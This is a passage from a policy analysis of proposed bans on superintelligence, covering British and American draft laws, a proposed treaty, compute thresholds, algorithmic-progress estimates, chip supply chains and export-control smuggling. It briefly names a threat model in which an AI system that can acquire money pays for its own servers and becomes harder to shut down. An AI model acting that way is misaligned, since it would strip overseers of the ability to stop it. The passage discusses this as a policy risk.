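| Safety research that raises capability | Legal below the pause threshold | No general exemption | Depends on the research rules |

A **coding assistant** is difficult to regulate because people can use it in the same way for legal and illegal work. Under the British draft, a bank could let an assistant rewrite its payment software, but an AI company that let the same assistant freely rewrite its training code would be pursuing an accelerant. Even selling the assistant could become risky, because skill at writing software overlaps with skill at breaking into it, and the draft requires the home secretary to write rules for abilities that are harmless in themselves but improve a forbidden one.

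Coding assistants pose a different problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues designed it to stop dangerous training while letting people keep using existing AI, but they warn that this works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained AI that can substantially automate AI development. After that, governments would also have to control how people run models, which requires more invasive measures. Given how much research OpenAI's agents already do, that point may come soon.

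How the British draft treats **chip layout** depends on who approves the design. An AI has material autonomy only if it influences the goals, designs or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. OpenAI could therefore have its models propose circuits for an AI chip, provided that engineers signed off at every stage. An engineer given two hundred proposals in a morning might approve them all without proper review. The draft's section on precursor skills discounts human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of material autonomy has no such wording. A company might comply by adding signatures while the AI did as much of the design as before.

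A **more efficient training method** is the hardest case for the American bill. Suppose a university group halves the computation needed to train any neural network, and tests the method only on weather models. Without breaking the pause, a developer could then use just under 10^25 operations to train a model that would previously have required nearly twice as many. The British draft does not count the discovery as an accelerant if people made it themselves. But it presumes a substantial risk if someone's work is "materially connected" with a significant improvement in a precursor skill. If a company used the group's method to train a model that was much better at hacking, prosecutors might rely on that connection. They would still have to show that the group had failed to consider the risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

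The treaty addresses such a method directly, and the proposal describes this kind of research as one of the main threats to the plan. Yet the weather group could do the work on fewer than 16 H100s, in runs too small to need approval. The hardware rules would then give inspectors no reason to visit, and only the prohibition on the research itself would apply.

A robot factory that made car parts would raise few problems under any of the three texts. If its AI also designed delivery vehicles, that might count as a precursor skill under the British draft, whose list of dangerous technologies includes vehicles and robotic systems "capable of causing physical harm". Read literally, that wording covers forklift trucks. A court would probably confine the list to technologies that pose a substantial risk to the public, since the draft uses those words too, but the manufacturer would still have to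 argue this in a case where the maximum sentence was life. A factory in which autonomous AI built servers for data centres would be a much clearer violation.

**Safety research** poses a problem for any ban of this kind because it can also advance the technology being banned. Researchers developed training from human ratings partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Under the British draft, good intentions are no defence. When judging recklessness, the court would consider extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not those meant only to manage its dangers. The draft also forbids automating safety research if doing so gives AI material autonomy over the design of training rewards, a kind of work that many plans for automated safety research involve.

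This problem is more awkward for Scher and colleagues, because they want the halt to end once researchers have a years-long record of solving safety problems. Their treaty must permit enough work on controlling powerful models to build that record, while forbidding work that makes the models more powerful. Studying existing models is fairly easy to allow. But if researchers find a method that makes models both more obedient and more capable, someone has to decide whether they may publish it.

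### People who do not know where their work leads

Vinge's unwitting developers of networks, interfaces and decision aids are a problem for a law based on intent. The British draft gives individuals a defence if they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they might, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An unwitting developer might meet all three conditions, at least until the government published a warning about that line of work.

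The treaty avoids this difficulty by restricting kinds of research regardless of the researcher's purpose. That works only for research that the authorities have already recognised as dangerous. Scher and colleagues would extend the rules to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but regulators could be as slow as the inventors of a new approach to recognise that it might lead there.

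Some of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, such as brain-computer links and biologically improved brains, are not AI. The American and British definitions concern AI systems, and Scher and colleagues discuss only AI. An implant's software might qualify as an AI system under the British draft, which includes any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. But if the person with the implant made the important decisions, the system would lack the independence that the precursor skills require. A gene-editing programme that produced people cleverer than anyone alive would not violate any of the three proposals.

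A ban that covers only AI leaves a gap for enhanced human intelligence. The gap matters if the purpose is to prevent the Singularity, since Vinge's definition does not depend on what kind of intelligence surpasses ours. It matters less if the purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and it is unlikely to matter soon. Current brain implants mostly restore lost abilities, such as moving a cursor or speaking. Biological improvement before birth is slow because children conceived in 2027 would not be ready to do research until about 2050. A ban on superhuman AI could provide decades of delay before this route became important.

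A more immediate loophole is a large team of people and AI agents. The team might do research that no person could do, even if people approve each step and no single component beats humans at most tasks. This resembles Vinge's second route, a network that becomes superhuman together with its users. The treaty would limit the training of new agents for such a team, but none of the texts forbids the team itself.

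### Whether the target can be specified

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has compared worrying about the control of superintelligence to worrying about the safety of jet airliners before anyone had invented the jet engine. Engineers could not have made jet engines safe without knowing how they worked. Similarly, if nobody has a design for superintelligence, legislators do not know what they are trying to regulate.

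The comparison is a strong argument against detailed safety standards, because those depend on the machine's design. But preventing a machine from being built takes less knowledge. If every plausible design needs some scarce input, a government can restrict that input without understanding the finished machine. Frontier AI today needs thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues base their treaty on restricting them. Officials can count chips and calculate FLOP without defining intelligence.

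That reply holds only if the input remains necessary. LeCun has long argued that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different approach. If he is right, a limit based on today's training runs might restrict the wrong research and miss the approach that matters. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They expect other approaches to AI to need far less computation than present methods, and say that the agreement they propose would not be robust if one succeeded. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence does not physically require much power. The objection is therefore not a good reason to reject a temporary limit on current methods, but it is a strong reason to doubt that one set of thresholds could prevent superintelligence permanently.

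### Narrow and wide definitions

A narrow definition makes a ban easier to break because it permits all the work except a small last step. Under the permanent part of the American ban, a company could improve its chips, training methods and research agents, and build a system just short of superhuman in most domains. If the company then broke the law, or someone stole its model, making the system superhuman might take little more work. The pause would make this harder for the largest models, but it is temporary by design, and the strength of what followed would depend on a department that does not yet exist.

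A wider definition stops developers earlier and affects more people who have no interest in superintelligence. ControlAI's draft treats the ability to acquire money as a precursor skill. This is reasonable, because a system that could pay for its own servers would be harder to shut down. But an investment firm wants its trading software to acquire money. If the software can do so without meaningful human direction, deliberately making it much better could count as facilitating superintelligence. So could the work of security companies that train AI to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would bring many university computing centres under monitoring, even if they used their chips only to study proteins or the climate.

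Both bills leave some of these decisions to officials, who can respond to new evidence faster than a legislature. ControlAI's draft would make the home secretary explain to Parliament how each required precaution reduces a specific risk, and why the precautions are adequate and no stricter than necessary. The home secretary would have to review that explanation at least every six months. Regular reviews could let officials correct bad rules, but they would also leave companies uncertain for long periods about which research was legal, and give them a strong reason to lobby whoever writes the next revision.

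Legislators can make the leaks much smaller by restricting all frontier AI research instead of trying to separate out superintelligence research. The second premise would then be false for much of the software loop, because improving general-purpose training methods would be illegal. It would still be true for chips, because only the British draft restricts AI-led design of AI hardware, and even under that draft human engineers may keep improving chips with AI tools if they approve the tools' proposals.

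## How a fixed limit weakens as chips and algorithms improve

If a ban leaves people free to improve chips, or fails to stop them from finding better training methods, a forbidden project will need fewer chips each year, until it fits under a limit that once seemed strict. A short calculation gives the time this takes, but it uses rates of improvement that researchers have found hard to measure.

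### The basic calculation

Suppose that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by *a* each year, and that better chips multiply the work one chip can do by *h*. The number of chips needed then falls by a factor of *a* × *h* every year. A fall by a factor of *K* takes

ln K / ln(a × h) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose K is 1,000, so that a project that needed 16,000 chips at the start of the ban eventually needs only 16. Suppose also that chips improve by 35% a year (h = 1.35). If algorithms improve threefold a year, the number of chips needed falls to 16 in about 5 years. If a ban slows algorithmic improvement to 20% a year, this takes 14 years, and if algorithms stop improving altogether, it takes 23.

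Algorithms matter much more than chips here. If chips stopped improving but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, shrinking the project to 16 chips would take a little over 6 years instead of 5. On these figures, better chips alone would take more than two decades. The five-year estimate holds only if researchers also keep improving AI training methods, which a ban can forbid. This is a problem for the case against a ban, which relies on ordinary technological progress.

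The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in FLOP and H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Better chips therefore do not loosen the treaty's legal limits, although better algorithms do. Better chips still make violations cheaper and easier to hide, because the same computing capacity fits into fewer machines and draws less electricity.

### How fast chips improve

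Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training, has risen by 36% a year, close to the rate in the illustration above. A broader measure in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) has grown by about 60% a year since 2015. Some of that growth came from less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little left to gain this way.

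Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A ban could therefore seem stable for a year or two and then weaken quickly when a new generation of chips goes on sale.

Faster chips would let the small firm in the earlier example reach 10^24 FLOP sooner. Its 16 H100s would need about five years at 40% of their top speed, rather than the half assumed there. Sixteen of Nvidia's B300 chips, released in 2025, would take two years. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists a 16-bit speed of 4 × 10^15 operations a second for the newer Rubin chip, so sixteen of them would take 15 months. In 8-bit arithmetic, they could finish in about 100 days if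 the firm still achieved 40% of their top speed.

A rule that allowed anyone 16 chips of any kind would have lost most of its force within one or two product generations. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this, but the rule has to specify how to compare chips. By 16-bit speed, a Rubin equals about four H100s. Epoch AI's price comparisons use a different measure, speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and by that measure a Rubin equals about nine. The treaty's allowance would cover about four Rubins by the first measure but only one by the second.

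### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Nobody can read the quality of an algorithm off a specification sheet. Researchers infer it from how much compute different models needed to reach the same score. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. All had taken standard tests of how well they predict text. In simplified form, the researchers assumed that

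error = u/N^p + v/D^q,

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training data, and u, v, p and q are constants. They then let N and D count for more with each passing year, as if newer models had more weights and data than they really did, and looked for the rate of increase that best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year.

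This average covers a decade that included one very large jump. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 when it arrived in 2017. That equals about two years of ordinary progress.

The threefold figure now looks low for current AI because it leaves out everything developers do after the main stage of training, including teaching models to reason at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses that the full rate is around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He says the evidence is weak. His 2024 study falsely assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. The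 *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious range of twofold to sixfold.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the average depends heavily on how one weights them.

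MIRI's figures measure the rate of catch-up, which is how quickly it becomes cheaper to reproduce what a larger model can already do. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a big one. Epoch AI points out that distillation does not let a developer go beyond the big model. If a ban holds, nobody will have a superintelligent model to copy, so catch-up rates probably exaggerate how fast the cost of superintelligence would fall.

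Catch-up rates apply to models that already exist. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is a hundred times the treaty's cap. If research continued and the compute needed to match those models fell 20-fold each year, a legal run could match them after about 18 months. If it fell threefold each year, matching them would take about four years. A cap on compute with no limits on research would therefore do little to stop current frontier abilities from spreading.

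### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that algorithms improve with time, whatever the size of the computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that much of the improvement appears only in large training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much extra compute each removal required. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, even after adding other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested.

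Gundlach and colleagues next trained transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Epoch AI reads the results as a 6.3-fold saving in compute at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the size of a notable training run in 2023, and got a 352-fold saving. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data added a factor of 3.7, which also varied with scale. Improvements that helped equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6 in eleven years, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts to about 9% a year.

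If this is right, a cap on compute also slows algorithmic progress. Developers who cannot train larger models miss the greater savings that existing methods would bring at that scale. They also find it harder to discover new methods of this kind, because an idea that would be valuable in a huge training run may look useless in a small one. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured could have come just from companies training existing designs at larger scales.

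There are good reasons not to rely on this too much. Gundlach and colleagues ran the LSTM experiments at less than 10^17 FLOP, so they had to extend the trend by about five powers of ten. They did no experiments on training data and left out reasoning and other later stages of training. Ho thinks better data explains much of recent progress, since models kept improving while training runs grew little. Better data might help small developers as well as large ones.

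The treaty's limits are also large by the standards of this study. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% of their top speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, fifteen times the scale at which the transformer's estimated advantage was 352-fold. A small covert project would therefore have the full benefit of the transformer. The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale protects a ban mainly against undiscovered methods.

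The formula gives very different delays depending on which measured rate is used. The table shows how long a thousandfold fall takes if chips improve by 35% a year. The last column leaves out better chips, as the treaty does by counting in H100-equivalents. The row for a 1.6-fold gain uses Gundlach's later estimate from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds model size and the amount of data fixed.

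| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Years, counting chips | Years, counting H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | MIRI, for catching up | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 9 | 15 |
| 1.09-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, gains at every scale | 18 | 80 |
| None | Research stops completely | 23 | Never |

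### Three reasons to restrict research

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute are not enough without limits on research, and one of their three reasons is that algorithms steadily improve. If they improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors monitor has to shrink by two-thirds each year to keep the same control over what people can build. The allowance of 16 H100s would have to fall to one after two and a half years, and the cap on training runs would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

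Sudden algorithmic advances also shorten the time a fixed limit remains effective. If algorithms are already improving threefold a year alongside chips, another 7.2-fold gain like the transformer's shortens that time by about 17 months. If research has almost stopped and only chips are improving, the same gain shortens it by six and a half years. A single breakthrough therefore takes more time off a ban that nearly stops research than off one that lets much of it continue. Sudden advances also give officials little warning, whereas steady progress lets them plan when to lower the limits.

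Finally, researchers might find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's methods. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the number of chips needed would fall suddenly to an unknown level. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates both new approaches and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can try to track down chips that have spread too widely, but researchers would still know any method that had been published.

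Research restrictions could help a great deal without working perfectly. Scher guesses that illegality would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. In the model of AI research described earlier, the pace of progress depends on research labour raised to the power λ. If labour falls to 5% of its former level and λ is 0.6, the pace falls to about a sixth. A threefold yearly gain then becomes a gain of about 20%, and the thousandfold fall in chips needed takes 14 years instead of 5. If the starting rate is tenfold, it takes about 10 years instead of fewer than 3.

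These figures assume that people do the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the work. A law that drove away 95% of researchers might remove much less than 95% of the effort if each remaining researcher had hundreds of capable agents and enough chips to run them.

### The stockpile objection

Critics of a pause often argue that chips would accumulate while it lasted, and that developers could use them all at once when it ended or failed. AI would then advance in one leap instead of gradually, leaving less time to notice and correct problems. These critics call the accumulated chips a compute overhang.

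The world already has enough chips for AI to advance very quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the total as of January 2026. One per cent of that capacity, running at 40% of top speed, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. If the total grew tenfold during a ban, one per cent could do it in two days. Epoch AI estimates that the total roughly tripled in 2025 and that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth would probably slow under a ban, because training larger models is one of the main reasons to buy chips, but companies would still want chips to run their existing models.

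*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growth in compute could undermine a treaty. Two countries agree to pause when one is six months ahead. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the other stopped, which gives its rival a year to find out and respond. But compute doubles every six months during the pause, which speeds up secret work. After two years, catching up would take only 5.74 months.

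In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping only while the response time is longer than about seven months. Below that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. The response time falls to this level after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never have reason to sign. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the example assumes faster growth in compute than Epoch AI's recent figures show. Whatever the exact numbers, inspectors have less and less time to catch a cheat if the stock of chips keeps growing.

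The objection is much weaker as an argument that a ban is worse than no ban. Without a ban, developers would use the same chips as soon as they could buy them, and would reach any dangerous level of capability earlier. A ban that collapses after ten years still delays that moment, unless it led people to build more chips than they otherwise would have. The drawback is that the last advances toward that level come faster. Whether the delay is worth this drawback depends on how people use it. In Gan's example, verified safety research by both countries during the pause extends the agreement to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

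Governments could also plan a gradual end to a ban by raising the cap on training runs in small steps. An unplanned collapse is more dangerous, and the surest protection against it is to have fewer chips. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using current AI, and they accept that this could let a violator move quickly.

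Barnett notes that governments that expect a ban may buy chips beforehand and hide them, so a long public negotiation could create stockpiles that inspectors later have to find. Stockpiled chips do lose some of their value with age. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop training frontier models on a leading chip about four years after its release. But old chips still work, and if the ban stopped everyone else from building larger models, a government with a hidden stockpile would have little competition.

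### How much compute is dangerous

The formula gives the time needed for a thousandfold fall, but nobody knows whether that is the size of fall that matters. That depends on how much compute superintelligence would take with the methods available when the ban begins. This can't be worked out from records of past models, which track only the fall in compute needed for things AI can already do.

An error in the estimate of how much compute superintelligence needs matters more when progress is slow. If it needs ten times as much as expected, a ban lasts 20 months longer when algorithms improve threefold a year, and almost eight years longer when they don't improve at all. If it needs a tenth as much, the ban is shorter by the same amount. A government could therefore measure both chips and algorithms well and still not know whether its limit would hold for three years or thirty.

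The formula also covers only training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model that can do most AI research by itself already exists, anyone who stole a copy could run it on fewer than 16 chips that same day, no matter how slowly chips and algorithms are improving.

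## Whether general technological progress could itself be restricted

If better chips and algorithms keep weakening a fixed limit, a government might try to restrict those improvements too. The third premise of the case against a ban is that nobody can stop general progress. The best-known dispute over this premise took place in 2000 and was only partly about AI.

### Joy, Kurzweil and More

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was most worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms. All three could produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected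 information, but Joy thought knowledge alone might let a small group cause mass destruction with the newer technologies. He also expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030.

Joy modeled his proposal on the American decision to abandon biological weapons, whose rationale was that rogue states and terrorists could easily copy such weapons once they existed. He admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce. Nuclear technology had divided fairly clearly into civilian and military uses, but companies were developing the three technologies he wanted to restrict as commercial products. Verification would have to operate on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and people would lose some privacy and freedom of action.

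The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that no one could shut down nanotechnology like a single project, because it results from a trend toward smaller parts throughout industry, which countless groups pursue for different reasons. He also argued that abandoning it would sacrifice medical treatments and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. Kurzweil quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had written that society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, computing and other fields. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's conclusion but agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled.

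The philosopher Max More replied more harshly in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered health, wealth and military power, and that forcing them to do so would be dystopian. If only responsible countries held back, he argued, they would disarm themselves. He also asserted that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail, but left the argument to a separate essay. Feasibility aside, he would reject relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he thought mere survival was not enough.

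Together, the two replies imply that a narrow ban would let the surrounding technologies improve until the forbidden one was easy to build, while a ban broad enough to stop them all would require more sacrifice and coercion than people would tolerate. Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. Machines that did reproduce could be designed to rely on a central server for their instructions, which it could withhold. More agreed that such rules would reduce accidents, but expected less careful developers to ignore them.

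Kurzweil's examples work because engineers can leave out the dangerous feature and keep the useful ones. A microscopic machine that delivers a drug doesn't need to replicate in the natural environment. Superintelligence is harder to restrict this way, because the broad ability that makes an AI system dangerous is also what customers pay for. But a government could still be fine-grained by restricting a physical input that dangerous projects need in bulk and most of the economy does not. Joy observed that ideas can be freely copied, while uranium has to be mined and refined. AI chips are more like uranium in this respect. The entanglement that Kurzweil described makes this approach easier, because development of a technology that depends on many others stops if any essential one is missing.

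### Five kinds of progress

A middle course is possible only if the technologies that contribute most to the feedback loop are also fairly easy to restrict. The table below compares five kinds of progress.

| Kind of progress | Contribution to the loop | Suppliers | Cost of restricting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Very large | A handful of major designers, led by Nvidia | High for AI companies and their investors, lower for everyone else |
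| Leading-edge chip factories | Very large | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | High, because phones and laptops use the same factories |
| Consumer electronics | Small, apart from paying for better factories | Thousands of companies | Very high, and spread over billions of people |
| Robotics | Small today, possibly large later | Many companies in many countries | High, and rising as robots improve |
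| Ordinary science | Usually small, but unpredictable | Millions of researchers | Extreme |

Trade figures suggest that a restriction on AI chips alone would affect only a small part of the electronics industry. Exports of semiconductors, computers and other goods that support AI reached $3.8 trillion in 2025, or 15% of world trade, according to research by the insurer Allianz Trade reported in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At about $40,000 each, they would cost some $240 billion, about 6% of the 2025 export total. The comparison is loose, since trade data can count a component again each time it crosses a border.

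Consumer devices are too weak to matter much by themselves. A top gaming card from 2022 is about a sixth as fast as an H100. At 40% of its top speed, it would need nearly five years to reach 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. But phone makers have often been the first customers for TSMC's newest manufacturing processes, so phone buyers help pay for factories that can later make better AI chips.

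Ordinary science is hard to restrict partly because nobody knows in advance which results will matter. Google's researchers first tested the transformer on machine translation. In 2016, an official trying to prevent superintelligence would have had little reason to restrict translation research.

### How an AI chip is made

Making an AI chip takes several steps, most of which only a few companies can do to the highest standard. Engineers first design the circuits with software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) supply most of this software. Restricting it would be less effective than restricting chipmaking machines, because existing copies would keep working and people could pirate new ones.

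A factory then uses light to print the layout onto silicon, layer by layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it. Export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, therefore uses older machines and has to expose some layers several times, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

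The factories are also difficult to copy. TSMC, in Taiwan, can fit about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre with the process it will use for Nvidia's Rubin chip. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million.

The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to avoid delays. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, by stacking memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The Chinese company CXMT is increasing its production, but memory is currently the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei, China's leading designer of them, can make. In a final step called packaging, a company joins the processors and memory on a shared base of dense wiring.

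Because of this concentration, a few governments could restrict nearly all production of leading AI chips, and inspectors could count the chips as they left a small number of factories. The supply chain would also be slow to replace, because no other company sells the machines that ASML makes. A company that loses access to chips, by comparison, can look for another seller the same week.

But blocking one step does not stop chips from improving. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its AI chips over the next two generations, by 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20%, so nearly all of that gain would have to come from making chips larger or putting more of them in each package. If governments froze manufacturing processes at today's level, Nvidia could use the same methods.

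### Evidence from export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can hold back AI hardware, although they apply to only some countries and are not meant to stop AI itself.

They have left China with far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, the most powerful of which performs about half as well as the four-year-old H100. Huawei's total output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate, that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States.

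Even this output depends partly on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made HBM, its production could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its whole domestic supply that year, it would still reach only about 11%.

Smuggling of finished chips has been a larger leak. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total compute. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false claims and undetected cases. The second is based on the number of sellers in China and the volume each one handled.

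The main uncertainty is how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes known, with a central estimate of 25%. Trade records provide an independent check on one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

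Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries and use them over the internet, which has generally been legal. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented chips to Alibaba and others, imported at least 136,000 chips from Nvidia. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

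In November 2026 the US export-control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which US officials consider likely routes for diversion.

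The rental threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days. The rule may limit China's share of the world's compute, but it would be far too loose to prevent every training run the treaty prohibits.

### Less compute, but how much less capability?

Export controls have limited China's chip supply more than the capabilities of its AI systems. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind the American frontier. Chinese developers have also begun to manage with domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion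 weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used to train new ones.

The small gap between the two countries is weak evidence that a worldwide restriction on compute would hardly slow the frontier of AI. Catching up is easier than going first, and if everyone had fewer chips, Chinese developers would have nobody ahead of them to follow.

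Looser controls would not necessarily have closed the compute gap either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed sales in December 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributes part of the shortfall in American chips to China's own policy of trying to do without them.

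The long-term effect of the controls depends on how quickly China can replace the foreign technology it cannot buy. Rhodium Group projects that with looser controls the United States will have three to five times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030. With strict, well-enforced controls, the projected ratio is 17 to 1 if China's chip industry struggles but only 5 to 1 if the industry does well. Strict enforcement thus makes a large difference only while China depends on foreign suppliers. Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that the restrictions encourage China to end that dependence.

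For a ban, the total number of missing chips matters more than China's share. The smuggled chips are only about 3% of the world's stock, but 660,000 H100-equivalents is more than 40,000 times what the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. If smuggling continued at this rate under a ban, the ban would fail as containment. A treaty that included China should greatly reduce smuggling, however, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China today, and under the treaty the Chinese government would have agreed to help find them.

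### A moratorium on data centres

A government could restrict the buildings that house chips instead of the supply of chips. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". Whatever their stated purpose, it would also cover sites with a capacity of more than 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

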